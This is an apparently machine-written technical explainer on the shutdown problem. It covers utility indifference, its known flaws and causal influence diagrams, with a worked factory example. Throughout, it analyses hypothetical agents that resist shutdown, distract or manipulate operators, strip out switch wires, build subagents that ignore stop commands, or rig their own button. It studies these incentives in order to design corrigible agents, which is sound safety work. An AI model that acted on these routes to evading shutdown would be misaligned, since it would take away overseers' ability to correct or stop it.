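# Testing the shutdown incentives of utility-indifferent agents with causal influence diagrams

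## The shutdown problem, utility indifference and its known flaws

Utility indifference is a method for designing an agent that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. The designer adds a compensating amount to the agent's reward whenever the operator asks it to stop, chosen so that the agent expects the same total reward whether or not the request comes. The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

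Five years later Armstrong and three co-authors reduced the difficulty to a toy problem and showed, mostly by constructing counterexamples, that the method fails in several ways. Other researchers have since studied the same problem using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of an agent's decisions, chance events and rewards, with arrows showing what causally affects what. A diagram lets researchers test for a bad incentive without first imagining a situation where it does damage.

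### Why a reward maximiser resists shutdown

The agents in question are maximisers, which take whichever action has the highest expected utility (or reward), a numerical measure of success. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot trained with rewards for the time a person spends talking to it. Ending the conversation lowers its reward, so the bot gains by steering the conversation away from goodbyes and, if the user tries to shut it down anyway, by opening a new chat window.

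An agent doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of a paperclip maker that resists the off switch only because it expects fewer paperclips once it is off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

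Many capable programs do not pose the shutdown problem. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which does not represent the possibility that people could switch it off and has no means of stopping them. The problem arises with an agent that represents this possibility and can act to prevent it, for example by disabling the off switch or copying itself to another server.

Hard-coding a shutdown routine does not help much against an agent that maximizes paperclips. If the agent can modify itself and still searches every option for making more paperclips, its options include deleting the routine, since being shut down would reduce the number of paperclips it makes.

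Another natural fix is to penalize the agent for deceiving its programmers, blocking the button and so on. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) rejects this fix because the penalty would counteract the agent's incentive to mislead people without removing it. The agent would keep searching for ways to mislead them that the definition of "deception" misses. The paper instead seeks an agent that has no incentive to resist correction, and it calls an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers correct it.

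### A problem in two steps

Their toy version has two decisions. The agent takes a first action, D1. The operator then either requests shutdown (H=0) or does not (H=1), and the agent sees which. It takes a second action, D2, and the story ends. (The letters are Carey and Everitt's. The 2015 paper speaks of a shutdown button and of whether anyone presses it.)

Two measures of success are on hand. The normal reward, R^N, is the programmers' first stab at writing down what they want, and nobody trusts it, which is why there is a button at all. The shutdown reward, R^S, scores how well the agent shuts down. Soares and colleagues simply assume that someone has supplied R^S, and they admit that this is unrealistic. An agent halfway through putting up a building might endanger bystanders if it let go of all its machinery the moment the signal arrived. The task is to combine R^N and R^S into a single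 reward that meets five desiderata:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if the operator requests it.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the request.
3. It has no incentive to bring the request about, by pressing its own button or in any other way.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises R^N.

These all concern the agent, and none requires the operator to ask for shutdown at the right moments. Carey and Everitt later addressed this gap with a property they call shutdown instructability.

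The obvious combination pays R^N if no request comes, and a fixed sum for shutting down if one does. It goes wrong for most choices of the sum. Take an agent that expects 10 units of R^N if it gets on with its job, and suppose that the operator is as likely to request shutdown as not. At a cost of 1 unit of R^N the agent can sweet-talk the operator, so that the chance of a request drops to 10%. For the same price it can provoke the operator and push the chance up to 90%. (The cost comes off R^N, so it bites only if no request follows.) The expected scores are:

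| Fixed payment for shutting down | Do the job | Prevent the request | Provoke the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent does best by preventing the request if the payment is 2, and by provoking it if the payment is 20. Provocation can be dangerous because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make its programmers press it. With these numbers, the agent does best by leaving the request alone only if the payment is between 7.75 and 10.25. If manipulation reduced the agent's utility by only a tenth as much, that range would shrink to between 9.775 and 10.025.

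Soares and colleagues prove in general that for any action that sacrifices some R^N to make a request less likely, some payment is low enough to make that action worthwhile, and that for any action that sacrifices R^N to make a request more likely, some payment is high enough. Thornley has since proved related theorems for a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximisers, and found an unpleasant trade-off: the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice early on to control the button later.

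A fixed shutdown reward of 10 keeps the agent indifferent only until its prospects change. If it then wins the lottery, it expects more from continuing than from shutting down, so it has a reason to prevent its shutdown. If it suffers a setback, it has a reason to get the button pressed. The programmers cannot know these expectations when they build the agent, so the reward has to change as the agent's prospects do.

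### The compensating reward

Armstrong's 2010 report starts with a person in a room holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, disarming the explosives would be wasted effort, and if it ever did defect, it would most likely leave them alone.

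To make the AI indifferent to whether an explosion happens, Armstrong places a chance event X between the detonator and the explosion, which almost always lets the explosion happen. In every world where it does, he takes the AI's utility, subtracts the utility the AI would have expected given an explosion, and adds the utility it would have expected given a dud. Both expectations are conditional on everything that happened before X. He prefers X to be a quantum measurement because its probability stays fixed, and because the calculation becomes zero divided by zero if the AI works out that a dud is impossible.

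The indifference correction is attractive because it can be applied without understanding the AI's utility function, and it leaves the AI's beliefs unchanged. One could instead try to make the AI believe that nobody will ever press the button, but Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, objects that this belief is hard to define in basic terms and that planting falsehoods in a potential superintelligence could have dangerous, unpredictable effects.

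Soares and colleagues use a variation on this technique. They drop the separate chance event and compensate the agent for the request itself:

    R = R^N               if H = 1
    R = R^S + f(D1)       if H = 0

    f(D1) = E[R^N | H=1, D1] − E[R^S | H=0, D1]

Here E[R^N | H=1, D1] is the normal reward that the agent expects after taking first action D1, given that no request comes. This part of f is a bonus that makes up for everything the agent loses by stopping, which removes its motive to prevent the request. The other part is a penalty that subtracts whatever the agent expects to earn from R^S, which removes its motive to cause the request.

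The term f depends only on D1, so it is a constant by the time the request arrives. Adding a constant to every option does not change which option is best, so after a request the agent maximises R^S, which means it shuts down. This resolves the apparent circularity in the definition, where the expectations depend on what the agent does at D2, and what it does at D2 depends on its reward.

(Carey and Everitt restate the rule as an algorithm. Its last line has R^N + f where Soares and colleagues have R^S + f, apparently a slip.)

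What the agent does at D1 follows in three lines:

    E[R | H=1, D1] = E[R^N | H=1, D1]
    E[R | H=0, D1] = E[R^S | H=0, D1] + f(D1) = E[R^N | H=1, D1]
    E[R | D1] = P(H=1 | D1)·E[R^N | H=1, D1] + P(H=0 | D1)·E[R^N | H=1, D1] = E[R^N | H=1, D1]

The two probabilities add up to one, so they drop out. Both must be above zero, or one of the conditional expectations is undefined. The agent therefore chooses its first action, D1, to maximize E[R^N | H=1, D1]. In the example from the table, doing the job now scores 10 and each of the two manipulations scores 9, regardless of how it changes the probability of a request.

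This is real progress, because the agent obeys the request, as the first desideratum demands, and will not give up any R^N to change the probability of a request. Until the request arrives, it behaves exactly like an R^N maximiser that is certain no request will come. However, R^S no longer appears in the last line, and the remaining R^N counts only in worlds where H=1. Each of the known flaws comes from one of these two facts.

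### Neglected buttons and disobedient machines

Armstrong himself pointed out one of these flaws in his 2015 paper. An indifferent AI has no motive to protect the button's setup, and may dismantle it if it needs extra raw materials. At D1 the agent counts only worlds without a shutdown request, so if a wire does nothing except carry the shutdown signal, the agent loses nothing by removing it. If the copper is worth anything at all, the agent will take the wire out. Armstrong concluded that indifference has to be combined with "more active measures".

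None of the five desiderata explicitly covers upkeep of the button, but under the 2015 paper's informal definition of corrigibility, an agent should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least notify the programmers. This flaw violates the fourth desideratum, on passing obedience along, if one reads it as broadly as Soares and colleagues do, to include the agent's upkeep of its own shutdown behaviour. It also undermines the first desideratum, though less directly, because an agent that would obey any request it received is of little use once requests can no longer reach it.

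Soares and colleagues use an imagined building project to show how an indifferent agent could create agents that do not shut down. The agent is about to write the software that will run all the heavy machinery. It could write software that safely stops the machines when someone presses the button, but that takes a little more time or computing power. The indifferent agent will not use the extra time or computing power, however heavily R^S penalizes machines that keep running.

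A made-up example shows how the compensation f cancels the punishment. Suppose the careful software gives the agent an R^N of 10, and an R^S of 0 if a request comes. The careless software saves a hundredth of a unit, so R^N is 10.01, but the machines keep running after a request and R^S is −1,000. With the careful software, f is 10 and the agent receives 10 after a request. With the careless software, f is 10.01 + 1,000 = 1,010.01 and the agent receives 10.01, so it prefers the careless software. Arbital credits this argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, and concludes "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

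The same goes for any preparation for an orderly shutdown. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a plain-language explanation of the 2015 paper, gives the example of an AI that coordinates drones around the world. Its designers would like the drones to land before it switches off. If arranging this in advance reduces R^N at all, the AI will not do it, and the drones may fall out of the sky after a shutdown request.

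This violates the fourth desideratum, and it is hard to see how a cleverer formula of the same type could avoid the problem. A true R^N maximiser would take the extra hundredth of a unit, so an agent that behaves exactly like one until the request arrives must take it too. The fourth desideratum is therefore in tension with the fifth, as Soares and colleagues acknowledge. They ask how much an agent should be willing to give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour, but do not offer a figure. The answer cannot be "any amount", since the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down if asked.

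It is less clear how far Armstrong's own version shares the problem. Soares and colleagues write that it avoids this particular failure, but Armstrong's companion paper only lists subagents without the updating component among the issues that a small tweak might resolve, and does not give the tweak. The underlying problem is short-sightedness, since an indifferent agent will sacrifice anything it may come to value later for a little extra value now. Armstrong calls this a feature of the setup, though perhaps an undesirable one. He had already warned in a 2010 report that keeping a self-improving AI indifferent would take great care.

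### Bad bets and managed news

The other two flaws come from the condition H=1. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call the underlying behaviour "effective disbelief" and explain it with a coin toss. If an agent's reward is fixed at a constant whenever the coin lands heads, the agent will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet on heads doesn't change its reward.

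A utility-indifferent agent would bet 1,000 units against 1 that no shutdown request will come, even if it thought a request 99% likely. If the request came, the compensation would cover the agent's loss, and someone else would lose the 1,000 units. Soares and colleagues mention such bad gambles as a consequence of acting on what amounts to a false belief. The agent technically satisfies the fifth desideratum, to maximise R^N otherwise, because it maximises R^N on the assumption that the button will not be pressed, but this is hardly what its programmers had in mind.

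This worry is as old as the proposal. A commenter on Armstrong's blog post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* observed that the AI would act as if it were certain the explosives could not go off. The commenter added that such an AI would still look cooperative as long as people had other ways of stopping it, and would defect only once it could survive all of those, so the explosives would make little difference. Armstrong replied, "Little difference - but maybe some", because the AI might deal with all the other countermeasures first, which would give people time.

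The strangest flaw is that the agent can gain by influencing when the shutdown button is pressed. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 units of R^N if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent maximises only the expected R^N given that the button is not pressed. If it just watches the toss, this expectation is 5. If it builds a tiny arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expectation rises to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the coin is still just as likely to land tails.

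That breaks the third desideratum, since the agent now causes its own shutdown. If an arm already exists that presses the button on heads, the agent has an incentive to remove it, which breaks the second. The same incentives could be dangerous in other settings. An agent that cannot reach its own button could commit itself to destructive acts whenever things go less than perfectly, so that its programmers shut it down in exactly those cases. An agent that expects its programmers to shut it down after what it regards as very good news has an incentive to modify the programmers. Arbital gives an example for a related proposal, in which the AI gives fixed weights to the two branches. An asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth, and the AI commits to pressing the button if and only if it hits, as though that would make the impact less likely.

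A reader in the same comment thread had come close to this years earlier. In the reader's example, an agent buys a lottery ticket that loses 1 unit with probability 99% and wins 99 units with probability 1%, for an expected value of zero. The agent also commits to dying if the ticket loses. It therefore survives only if the ticket wins, so indifference credits it with 99 units whether it lives or dies.

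Armstrong replied that his version blocks the trick because it compares only worlds with the same history up to X. By the time the detonator is live, the ticket has already lost, both in worlds with an explosion and in worlds with a dud, so the AI's compensation is the value of surviving with a losing ticket. The reader agreed. Soares and colleagues' rule lacks this protection because its f depends only on D1, so it averages over everything between the first action and the request, including the coin toss.

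*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* has a casino story that shows why one would want to recompute the compensation after every piece of news. A blue box holds 100 dollars if a covered coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. A red box holds a guaranteed 50 dollars, and the player gets it instead of the blue one if anyone presses a button. While the coin stays covered, the player has no reason to care about the button. Once the coin is uncovered, the player presses the button if it shows tails and stops anyone from pressing it if it shows heads. Adjusting the contents of the red box at that moment would restore indifference. Soares and colleagues say that with more steps, the compensation f needs separate terms for every partial history.

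This does not help in the example with the arm, because the agent learns the result of the toss and the state of the button in a single observation, with no moment in between for an adjustment. Computing a separate f for tails does not work either. Once the arm exists, there are no worlds where the coin lands tails and the button is not pressed, so there is nothing to compare with. This is the zero-divided-by-zero problem that led Armstrong to want a quantum measurement.

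Soares and colleagues thought this flaw might be fixable. An agent that treats its commitment to press the button as if it could improve the coin toss resembles one that follows evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news of having taken it would be. They cite the philosopher David Lewis, who criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news", and suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might do better than conditioning on the absence of a request. The following year, Jessica Taylor took up a version of that suggestion in what is now called causal indifference, which scores a policy in two imagined cases, one with the request set to "on" and one with it set to "off". Soares and colleagues thought the problem of machinery that ignores shutdown commands looked harder to fix. The compensation itself causes that problem, and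 removing the compensation would also remove the agent's indifference.

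## Drawing a shutdown problem as a causal diagram

One calculates the compensating reward by conditioning on the absence of a shutdown request or, for causal indifference, by setting the request to "off". The two methods can give different expected rewards, and the difference depends on what causes what.

### Observing and intervening

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, uses the example of a sprinkler and a lawn. The sprinkler is on half the time. The grass is healthy 90% of the time if the sprinkler is on, and 10% of the time if it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass can infer that the sprinkler is probably on. But if a gardener lays healthy turf, this has no effect on the sprinkler. The usual notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks an intervention with "do":

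    P(sprinkler on | grass healthy)     = 0.9
    P(sprinkler on | do(grass healthy)) = 0.5
    P(grass healthy | do(sprinkler on)) = 0.9

Calculating the second and third lines requires knowing that water makes grass grow, because records of sprinklers and lawns fit an arrow in either direction between sprinkler and grass. Given the right arrows, one models do(X=x) by deleting every arrow into X, setting X to x, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

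In Soares and colleagues' example of the coin and the button-pressing arm, conditioning on an unpressed button raises the expected R^N to 10. If someone instead sets the button to "unpressed" from outside, the expected R^N stays at 5, because the arm no longer affects the button and the coin is still fair.

Some questions need more than arrows and probabilities. Suppose a lawn is healthy. Would it have been healthy with the sprinkler off? Imagine a town where 90% of lawns need water and 10% thrive only when dry. In another town, 80% need water, 10% thrive regardless and 10% die regardless. In both towns, turning on all the sprinklers makes 90% of lawns healthy, and turning them off leaves 10% healthy. But if half the sprinklers are on, 10% of the healthy lawns in the first town would also have been healthy with the sprinkler off, against 20% in the second. (The towns are adapted from a pair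 of models in Carey's thesis, whose own percentages do not quite match each other.)

One can answer such questions with a structural causal model, in which each variable is a deterministic function of its direct causes and a random factor. The random factor stands for everything the model leaves out, such as the type of lawn. To find out what would have happened, one uses the evidence to update the probabilities of the random factors, makes the change, and runs the functions again.

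### Adding an agent

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the 1970s and 1980s to help people make better choices. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them in the other direction, to predict what a system will do if it has been trained to maximise some objective. There are three kinds of node:

- Decision nodes, drawn as rectangles, are the agent's choices.
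- Chance nodes, drawn as circles, are everything else that happens. They can be fully determined by their causes.
- Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds or octagons, are what the agent maximises. If there are several, the agent maximises the expected sum.

An arrow into a chance or utility node represents a direct causal influence, while an arrow into a decision node represents information the agent has when it decides. If no arrow runs from the shutdown request to a decision, and the agent can't learn of the request in any other way, it makes that decision without knowing whether anyone has asked it to stop.

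The agent supplies the function for each decision node, which is a rule that picks an action for each possible observation. A policy consists of one such rule for each decision. Once the policy is specified, the result is an ordinary structural causal model, in which one can intervene on any variable.

A causal influence diagram consists only of nodes and arrows. Adding the functions and random factors turns it into a structural causal influence model (SCIM), an idea that goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid in 2002. Many different models share the same diagram, so the diagram is useful when one can draw the arrows but does not know the numbers.

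Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends posts to a user. The decision D is whether to show political or apolitical posts, the chance node O is the user's opinions, and the utility U is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because some are more tempting than others, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. How many clicks would the system get if it showed political posts but the user's opinions were those that apolitical posts would have produced?

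The answer is a nested counterfactual, written U_{O_d}, where d is the decision to show apolitical posts. In general, U_{X_d} is the utility if the variable X alone were as it would have been under decision d. It takes two runs of the model with the same random factors:

1. Set the decision to d, run the model, and note the value x that X takes.
2. Return to the agent's actual policy, force X to be x, run the model again, and read off U.

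The alternative decision can therefore affect utility only through X. This separates the system's influence through the user's opinions from all other effects of its choice of post.

One objection to such counterfactuals is that no experiment can measure them directly, since nobody can show the same user both sets of posts at the same moment. Carey accepts that estimating them requires assumptions that can't be tested even in principle, and suggests looking for definitions of incentives that are easier to test. The objection is weaker when the designer has written down the whole model, as in the factory example below.

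### The formal shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt define a shutdown problem as a structural causal influence model with one agent and two decisions, which contains this path:

    D1 ⇢ H ⇢ D2 ⇢ S ⇢ U

As in the toy problem, D1 is the first action, H is the request, and D2 is the second action. S is 0 if the agent and any agents it has built have stopped, and U is the human's utility. Each dashed arrow stands for a chain of one or more ordinary arrows, so there can be other variables between the variables it connects. The model can also have variables and arrows that are not on this path.

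The diagram has separate variables for the decision to obey, D2, and shutdown itself, S, because a single variable could not represent cases where the two differ. They are the same for a simple machine, but an agent that used D1 to build machines that ignore the operator can choose to stop at D2 and still leave those machines running, so that D2=0 and S=1. If the operator can force a shutdown, there is an arrow straight from H to S, and the agent stops even if it chose to keep running at D2.

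H is a chance node, even though a person makes the request, because only the agent's decisions are under study. The operator can follow any rule, including a foolish one, so the model covers operators who are distracted, misinformed or asleep. The off-switch game, an earlier model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, instead assumes a human who is rational or makes mistakes in a particular mathematical pattern.

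Carey and Everitt argue that a single yes-or-no request, though it may seem a drastic simplification of human oversight, captures most of the difficulty, because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. The diagram can also represent any moment in a longer interaction, with D2 as the decision at that moment and D1 as everything the agent did before.

In the formal version of the chatbot example, the bot can manipulate its user. Half of users benefit from talking to it and half are harmed. U is 1 if the bot keeps talking to a user who benefits, −1 if it keeps talking to one who is harmed, and 0 if it stops. Without manipulation, users ask the bot to stop exactly when it harms them. Manipulated users do the opposite. A bot that doesn't manipulate users and obeys their requests gets an expected U of 1/2. A bot that manipulates users and obeys their requests gets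 −1/2, because it keeps talking only to the users it harms.

U is the human's utility, but the designers give the agent a reward R to maximise, which may match U poorly. We therefore treat R as the utility node when predicting the agent's choices, and use U to assess whether people are better off.

### A factory with a switch wire

In this example, an agent runs a factory. The operator can ask it to stop, and the agent always sees the request. The agent must send a signal through a switch wire to stop the machines. Before the operator decides whether to ask, the agent chooses one of three actions. It can maintain the factory as it is, strip out the switch wire and use the copper, or distract the operator with a stream of queries, which takes time away from production.

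| First action (D1) | Chance of a request, P(H=0) | Switch wire (W) | R^N if the machines keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain | 0.5 | intact | 9 |
| Strip | 0.5 | removed | 10 |
| Distract | 0.1 | intact | 8 |

If the machines stop, R^N is 0. The shutdown reward R^S is 0 if they stop and −4 if they do not. The functions are:

    H = 0 if E ≤ 5  (under maintain or strip)
    H = 0 if E = 1  (under distract)
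    H = 1 otherwise

    W = 0 if D1 = strip, otherwise 1
    S = 0 if D2 = 0 and W = 1, otherwise 1
    R = R^N if H = 1, R^S if H = 0

E, the random factor behind the operator's behaviour, works like a fair ten-sided die. On a roll of 3, for example, the operator asks for a stop if left alone but not if distracted. The arrows follow from the functions. D1 has arrows to H, W and R. H has an information arrow to D2. It also has an arrow to R, because the request determines which reward applies. D2 and W have arrows to S, and S has an arrow to R.

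This agent gets no compensation for being asked to stop. It has three possible first actions and four possible rules for responding to the request, which makes twelve combinations. Their expected rewards are:

| First action | Stop if asked | Always run on | Always stop | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Strip | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Distract | 7.2 | 6.8 | 0 | −0.4 |

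The best rule for D2 is to stop if asked. For an agent that follows it, the scores are:

    maintain:  0.5 × 9  + 0.5 × 0    = 4.5
    strip:     0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.0
    distract:  0.9 × 8  + 0.1 × 0    = 7.2

So the agent distracts the operator, then obeys the few shutdown requests that still come. It would pass a test that checked only whether it obeys, but in 40% of cases the distraction prevents a request that the operator would otherwise have made.

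Raising the penalty for ignoring a shutdown request would not help, because an agent that distracts the operator and obeys any request never incurs it. To beat maintenance, the distraction only has to bring the chance of a request below 43.75%.

The penalty does keep the agent from stripping the wire. An agent that received R^N whether or not the operator asked it to stop would strip the wire and keep running, for a reward of 10. With R^S, stripping the wire for its copper increases the agent's reward by 1 unit in the half of cases without a request and reduces it by 4 units in the other half.

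The table also shows that the two decisions have to be evaluated together. If the agent had to choose "stop" at D2 whatever the operator said, its best first action would be to strip the wire, the only way to keep the machines running. The main results of Everitt and colleagues are for models with a single decision. To apply them here, we can fix the rule for D2 as "stop if asked" and treat D2 as a chance node, which leaves D1 as the only decision.

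Nested counterfactuals can break these scores down. Suppose the agent maintains the factory and obeys, but the request is as it would have been under distraction. With R as the utility, the agent's utility in this case is written R_{H_distract}. On rolls of 2 to 5 the request disappears and the agent earns 9 instead of 0, which raises its expected reward by 3.6, from 4.5 to 8.1. This increase is the whole benefit of distraction, and it comes through H. Actual distraction yields only 7.2, because it also reduces production by one unit in the 90% of cases without a request.

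The same calculation for the wire gives R_{W_strip} = 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−4) = 2.5. Losing the wire lowers this agent's score by 2 units, and the copper adds back half a unit, so stripping scores 3.

The distracted operator's one remaining request comes on a roll of 1, but this choice is arbitrary and could have been 10. Using 10 would change which requests the distraction prevents, and the distraction would even cause a few new ones. The averages would stay the same, because nothing else in the factory depends on the die.

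### Choices that change the answer

The switch wire has its own node because formal definitions of incentives apply to variables in the model. Without a variable for the wire, one cannot ask whether the agent has a reason to keep it. Leaving it out can also change the predictions. A modeller who assumed that the machines stop whenever the agent chooses to stop would write S = D2. Stripping would then score 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, more than the 4.5 for maintenance, and would look like a harmless way to get copper. The more of the shutdown channel a modeller folds into the agent's decision, the fewer ways of breaking it the model can represent.

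A modeller also has to decide where the wire goes. In the factory, it runs from the agent to the machines, so an agent that removes the wire still knows that the operator wants it to stop. A wire from the operator's button to the agent would belong between H and D2. An agent that cut that wire would receive no requests, so it could follow the rule "stop if asked" without ever stopping.

The arrows must show real causes, and matching the probabilities is not enough. Everitt and colleagues show this in an appendix with two tiny models. In both, the agent sets D to 0 or 1 and the variable X copies it:

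    Model A:  X = D,  U = X + D
    Model B:  X = D,  U = 2 × D

Observing the agent's behaviour cannot distinguish these models, because in both, X is 1 and U is 2 when D is 1, and X and U are both 0 when D is 0. The models differ if the agent chooses D=1 but X is forced to the value it would have had under D=0. U then falls to 1 in model A, where the agent benefits from its influence on X, but stays at 2 in model B, where that influence is a by-product.

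This mistake is easy to make in the factory. Someone who watches it for a year will notice that the machines fail to stop exactly when the agent has chosen to strip the wire. They might draw an arrow from D1 straight to S and leave the wire as a side effect with no outgoing arrows. Their diagram would reproduce every probability. But suppose an engineer installs a new wire after the agent has removed the old one, which is the intervention do(W=1). In the real factory the machines can now stop, and the agent's expected reward rises from 3 to 5. The mistaken diagram predicts no change, and it implies that the agent could not have a reason to care about the wire.

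A second pair of diagrams in the same appendix differs only in the direction of one arrow. A change in Y may affect the agent's decision through X if Y causes X, but not if X causes Y. Suppose the factory's agent doesn't see the request itself, only a warning light that the request switches on. A diagram with the arrow drawn from the light to the request implies that the agent cannot respond to the operator at all. Older kinds of influence diagram allow both versions because they require arrows to be causal only downstream of the agent's decisions.

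Common causes need their own nodes too, since the models assume that the random factors are independent. If defective batches of material both reduce output and prompt the operator to request a stop, the diagram needs a node for the batch, with arrows to H and R. The absence of a request would then suggest good material, so conditioning on H=1 would give a higher expected R^N than setting H to 1. The factory has no such common cause, so with maintenance, R^N is 9 whether we condition on H=1 or set H to 1.

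What counts as the agent is also a modelling choice, and it can change which incentives a diagram shows.

This analysis assumes that someone knows the causal structure. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but point out that causal relationships often follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. Whoever installed the switch wire knows what it does, but it is harder to know what influences the operator.

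A fixed diagram is also awkward for representing relationships that change over time, or things that exist only if the agent creates them. Carey notes that game trees can handle variables that appear only on some branches, but then the effect of an intervention may be undefined wherever the variable is missing. The shutdown problem avoids this difficulty for subagents by including them in S. If the agent never builds any, S depends only on whether the agent itself has stopped.

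## Does the agent have an incentive to control the shutdown request?

The uncompensated agent in the factory distracts its operator because distraction leads to fewer shutdown requests. Utility indifference should remove this motive. To check whether it does, we need a definition of the motive itself, because an agent that can't distract its operator may have another way to reduce shutdown requests that nobody has thought of. There are two candidate definitions, and they can classify the same agent differently.

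### Value of control

Decision analysts use the value of control to measure how much someone would gain from power over an uncertain event, such as the weather. It is the best expected utility the agent could get if it could also set the variable X, minus the best it can get as things stand:

    max over π and g of E[R under policy π, with X set by rule g]
      − max over π of E[R under policy π]

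The rule g may set X differently depending on X's direct causes.

In the factory, the agent's best policy without direct control of H is to distract the operator and obey, which earns a reward of 7.2. If it could set H directly, it would choose H=1, so that no shutdown request came, and strip out the wire for a reward of 10. The value of control of H is therefore 10 − 7.2 = 2.8.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, called a positive value of control an "intervention incentive" and showed how to rule one out from a diagram with a single decision. Their method deletes any information arrows that an optimal agent has no use for. If no directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing the same way) then leads from X to a utility node, there is no intervention incentive on X.

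An agent may wish to control things it cannot influence. The 2019 paper notes that we may wish gravity were weaker, but can do little about it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives this problem as the reason for replacing the definition of an intervention incentive. Under that definition, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if no move could bring that about, so the definition overstates the incentives that shape the program's play.

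The same thing happens in the factory if we give the operator's die its own node. An agent that could set the die to 10 would never face a request, so the value of control of the die is also 2.8. But none of the agent's actions affects the die, so an engineer predicting what this agent will do can ignore that value.

Some of the value can also come from better information. In the 2019 paper's main example, a system recommends a daily calorie intake based on the step count from a fitness tracker. New firmware that made the count more accurate would improve the recommendations, so the system has an intervention incentive on the firmware, even though it can only recommend a number of calories.

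The older definition still has some merit, because modellers leave things out of their diagrams. Everitt and colleagues point to a Super Mario game that players can make run arbitrary code with the right sequence of moves. Few people would think to include that in a diagram of the game. If a variable has a high value of control, it is worth protecting in case the agent finds a way to influence it that the modeller missed.

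However, the value of control can also be too low. Suppose distraction always worked and took nothing from the agent's utility, so that the agent received 10 and no request ever came. The power to set H directly would then have zero value, because the agent would already have all the control it could use. A value of zero should therefore not reassure an operator.

### The instrumental control incentive

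The replacement asks whether the agent's utility depends on the influence that its own decision has through X. Carey, Langlois and their co-authors called this a control incentive in 2020, and the 2021 paper *Agent Incentives* renamed it an instrumental control incentive. It uses the nested counterfactual R_{X_d}, the reward if X alone were as it would have been under decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there are some observation o that the agent might make and some alternative decision d such that

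    E[R_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[R | o]

The right-hand side is what the agent expects from its policy. The left-hand side is what it would expect if it kept that policy but lost its particular influence on X. The definition covers every optimal policy because an agent may have several equally good ones. If its influence through X makes no difference under one of them, the agent can do as well as possible without that influence.

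In the factory, the agent observes nothing before D1, so we can ignore o. With the rule for D2 fixed as "stop if asked", the one optimal choice is to distract. Now suppose that the agent distracts the operator, with the usual loss of production, but that the requests come as they would have under maintenance:

    distract, with actual requests:                   0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2
    distract, with requests as under "maintain":      0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.0

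The two figures differ, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the request.

The agent has no incentive to control the die, because the die shows the same result whatever the agent does. The substitution therefore changes nothing, and both sides of the comparison are 7.2. If distraction always worked and carried no utility penalty, the agent would expect 10 with the actual requests and 5 with the requests as they would be under maintenance. Under the new definition, the agent therefore has an incentive in this case, where the value of control was zero.

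Carey's verbal description says an agent has an incentive to control a variable if it can increase its expected utility by influencing that variable. The formal condition uses "≠" instead of "<", so it also covers influence that lowers the agent's expected utility. Suppose the factory's agent can't distract anyone but can run the machines at top speed. This raises R^N to 20 but alarms the operator, which raises the chance of a request to 60%. The agent then expects 0.4 × 20 = 8, more than the 4.5 it expects from maintenance. If it ran the machines at top speed and requests were only as likely as under maintenance, it would expect 10. Under the definition, the agent has an incentive to control the request, even though the extra requests lower its expected utility by 2 units and it speeds up the machines despite them.

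So the incentive differs from an intention to influence the operator. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which formally defines intention for the same kind of model, intention concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, while an instrumental control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from control over the variable. To tell the two apart in the factory, one has to check whether a policy scores less or more without its effect on the requests. Distraction scores less, and top speed scores more.

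### Reading the incentive off a diagram

The graphical criterion for a diagram with a single decision D is short. An instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if there is a directed path from D to a utility node that passes through X:

    D ⇢ X ⇢ U

The factory has such a path, D1 → H → R, and a second one through the agent's response, D1 → H → D2 → S → R.

Carey and colleagues prove the criterion in two halves. First, suppose there is no such path. Then either no chain of arrows leads from D to X, or none leads from X to U. In the first case, a different decision would not have changed X, so replacing X with X_d changes nothing. In the second case, the replacement may change X, but the agent's utility does not depend on X. In both cases, the two sides of the definition are equal, whatever the numbers in the model.

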